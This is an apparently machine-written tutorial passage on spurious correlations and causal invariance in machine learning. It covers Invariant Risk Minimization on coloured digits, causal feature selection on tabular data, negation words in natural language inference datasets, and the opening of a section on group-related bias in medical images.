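Kavak and colleagues also measured how much the prediction changed for individual images, which they could do because they generated the images themselves. The label was linked to the height of a shape, and the bias feature was the shape's horizontal position. When they changed the horizontal position, the prediction of a network trained with one of their penalties changed by 0.058 on average, on a label that mostly lies between 0 and 1. The network was therefore nearly invariant to horizontal position.

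## Coloured digits: finding the feature to ignore by comparing several training sets

Every method so far requires someone to know what the bias feature is, or at least to guess something about it, such as that it is easy to learn. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) instead requires training data from several *environments*, such as different countries, hospitals or years, and a record of which environment each example came from.

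*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a network that relies on the landscape fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. Grass predicts "cow" well in both countries, but not equally well, whereas a cow's shape should predict it equally well everywhere. This difference suggests that grass is the feature to ignore. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which hides the difference because the photographs are no longer separated by country.

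### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a classifier into a representation R and a final step that turns R into a prediction. They call the classifier *invariant* if the same final step is optimal in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that

```
E[ Y | R = r ]   is the same in every environment where r occurs
```

If R includes the grass, the probability of "cow" given R differs between the two countries, so no single final step is optimal in both.

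In the simplest example from "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM), X₁ causes the label and the label causes X₂. The noise in the label has variance v, which depends on the environment. The best prediction from both variables is (X₁ + v·X₂)/(v + 1), which gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 when v = 10 and 0.95 when v = 20. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both environments, so this predictor is invariant. A constant prediction can be invariant too, so IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training error.

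*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, if the environments vary enough, a set of features is invariant exactly when it contains every direct cause of the label and none of its direct or indirect effects. The direct causes alone are the smallest such set, but larger sets can also be invariant, so invariance doesn't in general single out the direct causes.

An effect of the label can also pass if the environments vary less. In the bird pictures, the signal is an effect of the label, and it passes as long as the proportion of waterbirds is the same in every environment. If waterbirds are more common in one environment, the same appearance is stronger evidence of a waterbird there, so even a classifier that ignores the background is no longer invariant. We could instead require R to be independent of the environment given the label, which would allow for this change. But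 Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this requirement can fail when the signal itself changes, for example when some digits become more common.

Checking every possible final step is too hard, so they use a simpler penalty:

```
minimise   Σ over environments e:   error_e(f) + λ · (slope_e)²

slope_e = rate of change of error_e(w·f) as w passes through 1
```

The slope is zero if multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

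### Red and green digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

A classifier that ignores colour can't predict the random flips, so it is right at most 75% of the time in any environment. With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, more often than shape does. As with fur in the 80/90 example, the optimal classifier for the pooled training distribution therefore always predicts the label that colour indicates. It is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

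When shape and colour disagree, colour is right 57% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. So a classifier that combines shape and colour can't give the correct probability in both, but one that uses only shape can.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |
| Best possible for the pooled training distribution | 85% | 10% |
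| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network with ordinary training scores above 85% on the training data, so it has probably memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM makes the network rely much less on colour, but it still scores 6 points lower on the test data than a network trained without colour.

However, IRM's result depended partly on the test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across all three environments, including the test one, was highest. They did not tune ordinary training this way. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with a squared-error loss, IRM usually had a much lower test loss than ordinary training.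 But when they chose the IRM network by its performance in the training environments, its test loss was higher than that of a predictor that always outputs zero.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds a smaller advantage for IRM on another version of the task. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72% on the shifted data and ordinary training reached 69%. With 2,000 images, they reached 91% and 90%. The paper considers coloured digits a favourable case because the bias feature is simple and its relation to the label changes a lot between environments.

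### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for the linear case. The label is a linear function of the signal plus independent noise, and the input is a list of d numbers that mix the signal linearly with other variables. If a linear representation keeps r independent combinations of these numbers and is invariant across more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, it is invariant across all environments. With d = 100, the guarantee requires more than 100 environments when r = 10 and more than 52 when r = 50. They call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They have no similar theorem for nonlinear representations.

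Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find exactly how many environments IRM needs in a similar model. The label shifts the averages of the signal and of k bias features, and the bias features' shifts differ between environments. With more than k environments, apart from rare coincidences, every linear representation that meets IRM's criterion and helps to predict the label uses only the signal. With k or fewer, there is generally a representation that uses bias features, meets the criterion and has a lower training error than the best classifier that ignores them. IRM then selects the wrong classifier, even with unlimited data from each environment.

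For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a picture's greenness and brightness each equal the label times some strength, plus independent noise of variance 1.

| Environment | Strength of greenness | Strength of brightness | Strength of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| New | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Neither feature is invariant, but their sum predicts the label equally well in both training environments. A classifier that uses only the sum therefore meets the criterion, and it is right 98% of the time. If the signal is a single feature of strength 1, a classifier that uses only that feature is right 84% of the time. In the new environment, the classifier based on the sum is right 8% of the time. Adding a third training environment like the new one would have ruled out this classifier.

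The coloured digits have one bias feature and two environments, which may be why IRM works fairly well on them. A photograph's background can vary in many more ways, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real problems to have far more bias features than environments.

For nonlinear representations, one can construct a classifier that uses only the signal when an example's bias features are typical of a training environment, and uses all the features otherwise. Nearly all the training examples are typical, so the classifier's penalty is extremely small. In an environment far from the training ones, nearly all the examples are atypical, so the classifier behaves like an ordinarily trained one. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it is wrong at least about 97% of the time.

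Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ordinary training in this setting. But they prove only that a classifier can score well on IRM's objective without improving on ordinary training, not that training with IRM would find one. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction of this classifier relies on training environments that barely overlap.

### A classifier that uses colour and passes the practical test

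The failure that Kamath and colleagues found has a different cause. It occurs even in a simplified version of the coloured digits with one bit for shape and one for colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Shape is now the better cue in both environments, so a good classifier gains little from relying on colour.

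In the table below, an output of 1 means complete confidence in the label that shape suggests, and 0 means no preference. The loss is half the squared error in a test environment where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Classifier | Output when colour agrees with shape | Output when they conflict | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
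| IRM with a strict practical penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

All three always choose the label that shape suggests, but IRM's confidence depends on colour even more than with ordinary training.

The reason is that the practical penalty checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same factor would help. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, the correct outputs are 0.95 when the cues agree and 0.38 when they conflict. IRM's outputs are slightly too high in one case and too low in the other, and these errors cancel exactly when both outputs are scaled by the same factor. A final step that could adjust the two outputs separately would detect both errors.

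Adding more environments of this kind doesn't help. For squared error, the slope is zero when the average of f·(f − Y) is zero. This average changes linearly with how often colour agrees with the label, so if it is zero at two agreement rates, it is zero at all of them. Let a be the output when the cues agree and b the output when they conflict. Apart from the constant zero, the solutions are a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour, and two solutions with a + b = 1.25, which use it. IRM picks the solution with the lowest training error, which here is one of the two that use colour, with a = 0.96 and b = 0.29.

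When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these proportions, IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss. IRM was less harmful than the calculation predicts, but it no longer had an advantage over ordinary training.

Limited data adds another difficulty. Suppose shape really disagrees with the label 25% of the time in each of three environments, but the sampled rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small errors for colour. Kamath and colleagues found that a strict penalty then leaves only the predictor that always outputs zero. A weaker penalty tolerates sampling noise, but there is no established way to choose its strength. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the problem "doubly underspecified", because developers see only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each.

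The environment labels may also be missing. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method called ZIN, which uses additional information about each example to learn how to divide the data into environments. Somebody must again choose information that is related to the bias.

### Do causal features transfer better on real data?

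Tables of personal data allow a more direct test of the idea behind IRM, because their columns have meanings. A researcher can select the columns that cause the label instead of relying on an algorithm to find the stable features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has data from different groups or settings, called domains, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in another.

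They used published research and advice from a medical practitioner to sort the features:

| Group | Rule | Examples for predicting diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | also includes features that plausibly affect the label, or may both affect it and be affected by it | obesity, diet, physical activity |
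| Anti-causal | the label almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue | high blood pressure, heart disease, current health insurance |

The domains in the diabetes task are racial groups. Of its 25 features, 4 are causal, 17 are causal or arguably causal, and 6 are anti-causal.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, followed by those that used only the causal ones. In 7 tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the training domains to the new one with all features than with the causal features. Five tasks had anti-causal features, and in all five, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain, although in theory they should transfer badly.

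On the eight tasks with enough training domains for IRM, neither it nor four other causal methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt chose settings using only the training domains, so no method benefited from the test data. They also cite earlier image experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, in which no method for transferring to new domains consistently beat ordinary training.

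The comparison is somewhat unfair to the strictly causal features. In two of the hospital tasks, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with causal features mostly predicted the more common label. Such a model can lose accuracy in a new domain because that label is less common there. The arguably causal features are a fairer test of whether causal knowledge makes predictions more stable. In 15 tasks, their loss of accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set, so they gave no visible gain in stability to make up for their lower accuracy.

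Mistakes in sorting the features probably don't explain the results. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. There, removing the skill that the question tested, one of the clearest causes in the study, improved accuracy in the new domain.

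### Were the shifts of the right kind?

Nastl and Hardt stress that their results don't contradict the theory, which guarantees that causal features give the lowest *worst-case* error when other features can change by any amount. The theory assumes that the data include every direct cause of the label, and that these causes affect the label in the same way in every domain. Nastl and Hardt doubt that these assumptions hold in their datasets. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in the new domain only when the shift was strong.

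The coloured digits show how large a shift may be needed before ignoring colour helps. As with fur, colour remains the better cue wherever it agrees with the label more often than shape does. A developer should therefore use colour if it agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the training sets and 78% of the time in deployment. If most shifts between real domains are about this size, using every feature is the better choice.

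Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation. They argue that if every domain is a reweighting of the others, with no weight equal to zero, then the optimal classifier for one domain is optimal for all. This is too general, because the coloured-digit environments are also reweightings of one another, yet following colour is optimal at 90% agreement and performs very badly at 10%. The argument works if the weights depend only on the features, because the probability of each label given all the features then stays the same. If the domains differ only in this way, that would explain why the full set transfers well.

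Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, instead attribute the problem to hidden confounders of the features and the label. When such a confounder changes between domains, the relation between the recorded causes and the label can change too. In one of their simulations, the label rises with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls, and so does a model trained with IRM. Adding summary statistics about each environment, or a feature that is informative about the hidden confounder, improves the predictions. This would explain why features that don't cause the label helped in Nastl and Hardt's tables.

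Causal information may be more useful for guiding the construction of new features than for deciding which ones to discard. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal structure to build new features from existing ones. On census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance across three shifts to another state or a later year. In two of those shifts, a competing method based on correlations did worse than the unprocessed features.

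A few labelled examples from deployment can also help decide which features to trust. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* A developer who knows only part of the causal graph trains several models, each on a set of features that may be invariant, and uses n labelled deployment examples to choose between them or combine them. With enough training data and some limits on the shift, this works if the best model's error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(number of models)/n. If the gap is much smaller, no method can reliably exploit it. Larger shifts tend to produce larger gaps, which makes causal knowledge more useful. In the coloured-digit test environment, the gap is so large that ten labelled images would usually suffice, because a classifier that follows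 shape would get seven or eight right on average, while one that follows colour would get only one.

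## Negation words in sentence pairs: a correlated feature that a good reader still needs

Unlike fur colour, backgrounds and digit colours, negation words can affect the correct label. In datasets for natural language inference, such as MNLI, each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and the label is "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Words such as "not" and "nobody" are strongly correlated with contradiction, and a classifier that relies on them alone never compares the two sentences. But a reader still needs the "not" to tell that "The shop is not open" contradicts "The shop is open".

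The correlation arises largely because crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and negating the premise is an easy way to contradict it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, paired with the contradiction that she is not taking money for them. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, and about 53% of the time on its successor MNLI, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found that 2,368 of the SNLI training pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not.

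### Necessity and sufficiency

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, by Joshi, Pan and He, separates features like "not" from irrelevant ones such as the punctuation in a film review. In their causal model, a common cause C, such as the writer, produces all the words of a text, and some of the words affect the label Y:

```
film title:   "Titanic" ← C → "brilliant" → Y
negation:     "not" ← C → other words → Y,   and also   "not" → Y
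```

A film's title is correlated with the label only because people who write about famous films tend to praise them, which Veitch and colleagues call a purely spurious association. Negation words also have a spurious link to the label, because the crowd workers used "not" more often when they had to write a contradiction. But they have a real link as well, since "not" changes what a sentence means.

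To measure the difference, Joshi and colleagues use two quantities from Pearl's work on causation. For a feature value b and a label y, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

```
PN = P( Y(B≠b) ≠ y  |  B = b, Y = y )
PS = P( Y(B=b) = y  |  B ≠ b, Y ≠ y )
```

Y(B≠b) is the label the text would have if something else replaced b. PN is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if it lost the feature. PS is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if it gained the feature. Both are averages over the rest of the text.

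For a small example, take the premise "The shop is open" and eight equally common hypotheses:

| With "not" | Label | Without "not" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is not open | contradiction | The shop is open | entailment |
| The shop is not closed | entailment | The shop is closed | contradiction |
| The shop is not busy | neutral | The shop is busy | neutral |
| The closed shop is not busy | contradiction | The closed shop is busy | contradiction |

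Two contradictions contain "not". Deleting it changes the label of "The shop is not open" but not that of "The closed shop is not busy", so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1/2. Two of the hypotheses without "not" aren't contradictions. Adding "not" turns "The shop is open" into a contradiction but leaves "The shop is busy" neutral, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is also 1/2. Adding or removing "!!" at the end of any of these sentences doesn't change the label, so its PN and PS are both 0.

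In this set, "not" is uncorrelated with contradiction, since half of the sentences are contradictions with or without it. Now suppose crowd workers write "The shop is not open" nine times as often as each of the other sentences. Ten of every twelve sentences with "not" are then contradictions, and PN rises to 9/10. So PN depends on both what the word means and how people collected the texts.

Joshi and colleagues define the *spuriousness* of a feature as 1 − PS, which is 1 for "!!" and 1/2 for "not". They admit that this may make every feature in language spurious to some degree, because context can always change a word's effect. The score can also be too low. If we keep only the first two rows of the table, adding "not" to the one sentence that isn't already a contradiction makes it one. PS is then 1 and the spuriousness of "not" is 0, although only half of the sentences with "not" are contradictions.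 This happens because PS doesn't count the contradictions that adding "not" removes. The two probabilities are more useful for describing what a feature does than for deciding whether it is spurious.

To estimate PN on real pairs, the researchers had a language model replace the feature in 20 random examples and then labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0 for punctuation, and 0.7 for lexical overlap (most of the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise). Overlap is correlated with entailment, but it can also affect the label. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but not if we replace "doctor" with "guard" in one of the sentences. With only 20 examples, the true PN for negation could be 0.6 or 0.9, but it is clearly above 0.

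In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) use "necessity" and "sufficiency" in a different sense. They train a classifier to raise the necessity and sufficiency of the components of its representation, which they estimate by removing a component and checking how the classifier's output changes. This measures what the classifier uses rather than what the label depends on. A classifier that predicts "contradiction" whenever it detects "not" could therefore have a component that is highly necessary in this sense. Zhou and Zhu also reweight the examples to counter this kind of bias, and they treat negation in MNLI simply as spurious.

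### Invariance for one, use in context for the other

If a feature is irrelevant, the classifier's output should stay the same when the feature changes. Matton and colleagues enforce this without retraining. Suppose a model predicts occupations from biographies and relies partly on gender. For each biography, a second model generates versions with different names and pronouns, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the first model's predictions on these versions. Matton and colleagues prove that, on the bird-picture graph, the best risk-invariant classifier has this form if each version's weight is the probability in training of its gender given the occupation-related content.

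The same procedure would ruin a classifier that reads negation correctly. Such a classifier gives "The shop is not open" a 100% probability of contradicting the premise and "The shop is open" 0%. Averaging the two probabilities with equal weights gives 50% for both sentences.

For a necessary feature, the output should change with the feature in the way the rest of the text requires. Testing this is harder than testing invariance, because we have to keep the feature fixed and change other words until the label changes, and the classifier might then fail because of those other words. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this problem with lexical overlap. They trained two language models on MNLI and tested them on two sets of pairs with high overlap, one from MNLI itself and the other HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap.

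| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, other | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

HANS results suggest that BERT predicts entailment almost whenever the words overlap. But on the MNLI pairs, the difference between the labels is only 14 points. Many of the HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't entail that they did. A low score on HANS can therefore mean that a model relies on overlap, that it hasn't learned how "probably" changes a sentence's meaning, or both.

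### What debiasing did to each kind of feature

Balancing the data removes the correlation between a feature and the label, as reweighting did for the birds. Joshi and colleagues tested balancing on lexical overlap and on an artificial feature, "!!". They added "!!" to a quarter of the MNLI hypotheses, and 90% of those hypotheses were neutral. For each feature, they balanced the labels within each group of pairs, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. With "!!", accuracy was about the same in both groups. With overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap had carried no information about the label in training.

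They explain this by the other features that each group requires. With high overlap, recognising an entailment may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while with low overlap it may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. This is plausible, but the comparison is biased in favour of "!!" because the researchers inserted the punctuation themselves, so the two groups contained similar sentences. A naturally occurring irrelevant feature, such as the title of a film, would come with different vocabulary and might also transfer badly. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of necessity from the effect of this difference in content.

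Balancing can still help with a necessary feature, because it gives more weight to rare combinations that the model has not learned well. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs in a widely used version of MNLI are entailments with a negation word. (The negation words are "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", but "not" is left out.) A model may get these pairs wrong because it treats negation as a sign of contradiction, or because it has seen too few entailments with negation to learn how they work.

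Removing the feature from the representation is riskier. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly found the direction in the representation that best predicted the feature and deleted it. After about 300 rounds, lexical overlap was mostly gone, and accuracy on high-overlap pairs that weren't entailments had dropped sharply. Deleting "!!" did little harm. The effect of deleting negation was in between, with overall accuracy staying high for longer than with overlap and then dropping suddenly. A penalty that makes an inner layer independent of negation could do similar damage. The conditional penalty that helped Veitch and colleagues on MNLI acted only on the final output.

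### Why a debiased model still represents "not"

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the harder they pushed language models towards unbiased predictions, the more easily a simple classifier could recover the bias from the models' representations. This is surprising, because debiasing would seem to make a model represent the bias feature less clearly.

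Joshi and colleagues argue that this is what we should expect of a necessary feature. To understand "not good", a model has to represent the combination, and the presence of "not" can be read from that representation. An irrelevant feature has no such use, so a model is less likely to keep representing it once it stops predicting the label. They measured how easily each feature could be read from RoBERTa's representation after several kinds of training. The figures below show roughly how much the representation shortens a description of which examples have the feature, so a higher figure means the feature is easier to read.

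| Training method | Negation | Lexical overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balancing by discarding examples | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Product of experts and debiased focal loss give less weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets right. Group DRO is the method from the Waterbirds comparison.

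None of the methods made negation or overlap harder to read from the representation. Two made "!!" much harder to read and one made it slightly harder. Debiased focal loss made it slightly easier, which doesn't fit the explanation. Even at 10.2, a simple classifier could still detect whether "!!" was present with 97.7% accuracy. Being able to read a feature of either kind from a representation doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on it.

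Joshi and colleagues got a cleaner result from a synthetic experiment. Each input was a sequence of ten symbols, and the feature was whether the symbol "2" appeared anywhere in it. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched, so "2" was irrelevant. In the other, the presence of "2" reversed the label, much as "not" does. They varied the correlation between "2" and the label and trained a small network each time. As the correlation weakened, the feature became harder to read from the network in the first task but stayed easy to read in the second, even with no correlation.

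### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. A *competency problem* is a task in which each word, taken alone, leaves all the labels equally likely. "Amazing" is correlated with favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that one word.

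They model the way human bias creates such correlations as follows. A person draws examples from an unbiased source, in which half the texts with "amazing" are positive, and rejects each negative one that contains the word with probability r. For every positive text with "amazing" there are then 1 − r negative ones, so

```
P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)
```

With r = 0.05, this share is 51.3%. A standard test divides the difference between the observed share and 50% by the share's expected random error, which shrinks as the number of examples n grows. The result is about 0.8 when n = 1,000 and about 8 when n = 100,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes even a slight bias detectable but does not reduce it. In SNLI, the test found a very large number of words correlated with a label.

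Models learn some of these correlations. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. The probability it assigned to entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the words most strongly associated with that label than for those least associated with it. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They caution that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence. The model may also have relied on these correlations only because a single word gave it no other information to use.

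Eisenstein tests the claim on a small artificial grammar. Each review has a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb that may be negated ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. Three numbers control the correlations:

```
(1 + α)/2   share of pizza reviews that are positive
β+          share of positive reviews with a verb that isn't negated
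β−          share of negative reviews with a verb that isn't negated
```

If α = 0.6, then 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, so "pizza" is correlated with the label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment. If β+ and β− are both 1/2, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" is correlated with the label, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment.

All three kinds of word are uncorrelated with the label only if α = 0 and β+ = β− = 1/2. Half of the favourable reviews would then have to use phrases like "isn't disappointing". Suppose instead that there are equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, and that reviewers negate the verb in 10% of the favourable ones and 20% of the unfavourable ones. "Isn't" then appears twice as often in unfavourable reviews, and 82% of the reviews with a positive adjective are favourable. These correlations don't require anyone to be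 biased. Eisenstein recommends removing correlations only for words, like "pizza", that don't affect the label. He also points out that "isn't" and "delicious" both correlate with the label and affect it, so anyone who wants to treat negation as an artefact and the adjective as legitimate needs another reason.

Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, but they object that it isn't evidence of understanding. A test set in which no single word helps predict the label is therefore a sensible way to check whether a model combines words correctly. It doesn't follow that a review classifier should learn to treat "amazing" or "not" as uninformative.

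Removing the correlations between single words and labels may not force a model to understand the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a four-phrase training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misjudge "not very good". If the pairs were balanced too, the model would have nothing to learn from. They also argue that a model needs default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, for the many texts that don't say otherwise.

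Serrano and colleagues reweighted three datasets, including SNLI, to reduce thousands of single-word correlations at once. They then compared the trained models' accuracy on examples where a word appears with its usual label and on examples where it appears with another. Reweighting narrowed the difference somewhat, but strong evidence of bias remained. It had also strengthened correlations between word pairs and labels, which the models could use to reproduce the old pattern. However, the test assumes that an unbiased model would be equally accurate on both groups. If entailments with "nobody" are harder to understand than contradictions with "nobody", as Joshi and colleagues' account suggests, a model could fail the test without using "nobody" as a shortcut.

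### Finding shortcuts and checking them by rewriting

A correlation in the dataset doesn't show whether a trained model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts automatically and then checks each one by intervention. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. On MNLI it made 625 proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty code, kept patterns associated with a label in two separate samples, and selected ten. A language model then rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a different model checked the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the classifier was using the pattern.

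One of the ten patterns was a negation word in the hypothesis, which multiplied the odds of contradiction by 2.86. Rewriting the hypothesis without it lowered the classifier's probability of contradiction by 7.9 percentage points on average. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, including negation.

This 7.9 is probably too high for the effect of negation alone. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the rewriting removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe the figure as an upper bound. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, six no longer had their original label. If all six had stopped being contradictions, even a perfect classifier's average could have fallen by up to 6 points.

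The pattern most strongly associated with its label was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, which multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten. Neither model passed the test for this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it, because the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and the average fall was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation.

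The paper also describes negation as "logically independent" of the relation between the two sentences. This appears to contradict Joshi and colleagues because the two papers intervene on different things. Estimating PN means replacing "not" and letting the label change, as when "The shop is not open" becomes "The shop is open". UNMASK changes the wording but keeps the label, as when the same sentence becomes "The shop is closed". A good reader's answer should change in the first case and stay the same in the second. It therefore makes sense to require the same answer after UNMASK's rewriting, even when negation is a necessary feature, because the rewriting removes the word but keeps its meaning.

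This also explains a result on film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns of sentiment words, such as "stupid" and "excellent", and found that a classifier used none of them as a shortcut. The classifier surely relied on sentiment words, but it gave almost the same answer when a rewritten review expressed the same opinion differently.

They then used the MNLI patterns that passed the test to reweight training. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

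A model can also give a necessary feature too little weight. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight language models pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models ranked the correct answer above an incorrect one for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, and some completed the second example with "bird". Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the model towards the correct answer. The models processed the negation, but the association between flying and birds often outweighed it. When the researchers switched off the components that carry information between words in the later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They used the same prompts to choose the best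 layer to start from in each model, so the improvement might be smaller on new prompts.

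## Medical images: three ways a patient's group becomes a clue to the diagnosis

A patient's sex, age or race can be correlated with a diagnosis because of how hospitals select, scan and label patients, or because some diseases really are more common in some groups. As with negation words, the classifier may need part of the correlation and should ignore the rest. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses causal graphs to sort these correlations into three kinds.

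They distinguish the disease that a patient really has, D, from the recorded label, Y, which may be wrong. B is the patient's group. The image has two parts. S contains the features that the disease causes, such as the shape of a skin lesion, and X_B contains the features that the group causes, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. If the groups are hospitals, X_B can include traces of the scanner's settings. In the simplest case, the graph has three separate arrows:

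```
B → X_B        D → S        D → Y
```

A distribution is *unbiased* if the group features add nothing to what the disease features already reveal about the label:

```
Y ⟂ X_B | S,    or equivalently    P(Y | S, X_B) = P(Y | S)
```

The graph above satisfies this definition because no path connects X_B to Y. An arrow from the group to any of the other three variables creates such a path:

| Difference between groups | Added arrow | Path from the group features to the label |
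|---|---|---|
| Presentation (how the disease looks) | B → S | X_B ← B → S ← D → Y |
| Prevalence (how common it is) | B → D | X_B ← B → D → Y |
| Annotation (how people label it) | B → Y | X_B ← B → Y |

Their example of a presentation difference is ultrasound. Doctors in different places refer patients at different stages of a disease. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are ill, and 20% of the healthy patients at both have a small shadow on the scan. At the hospital that scans early, 60% of the ill patients have a small shadow. At the other, only 10% do, because in most of them the disease has progressed further. A small shadow then means a 75% chance of disease at the first hospital and a 33% chance at the second. Knowing the hospital doesn't help with the diagnosis until we see the scan, because the hospital and the disease both affect what the scan shows (S), and conditioning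 on S opens the path between them.

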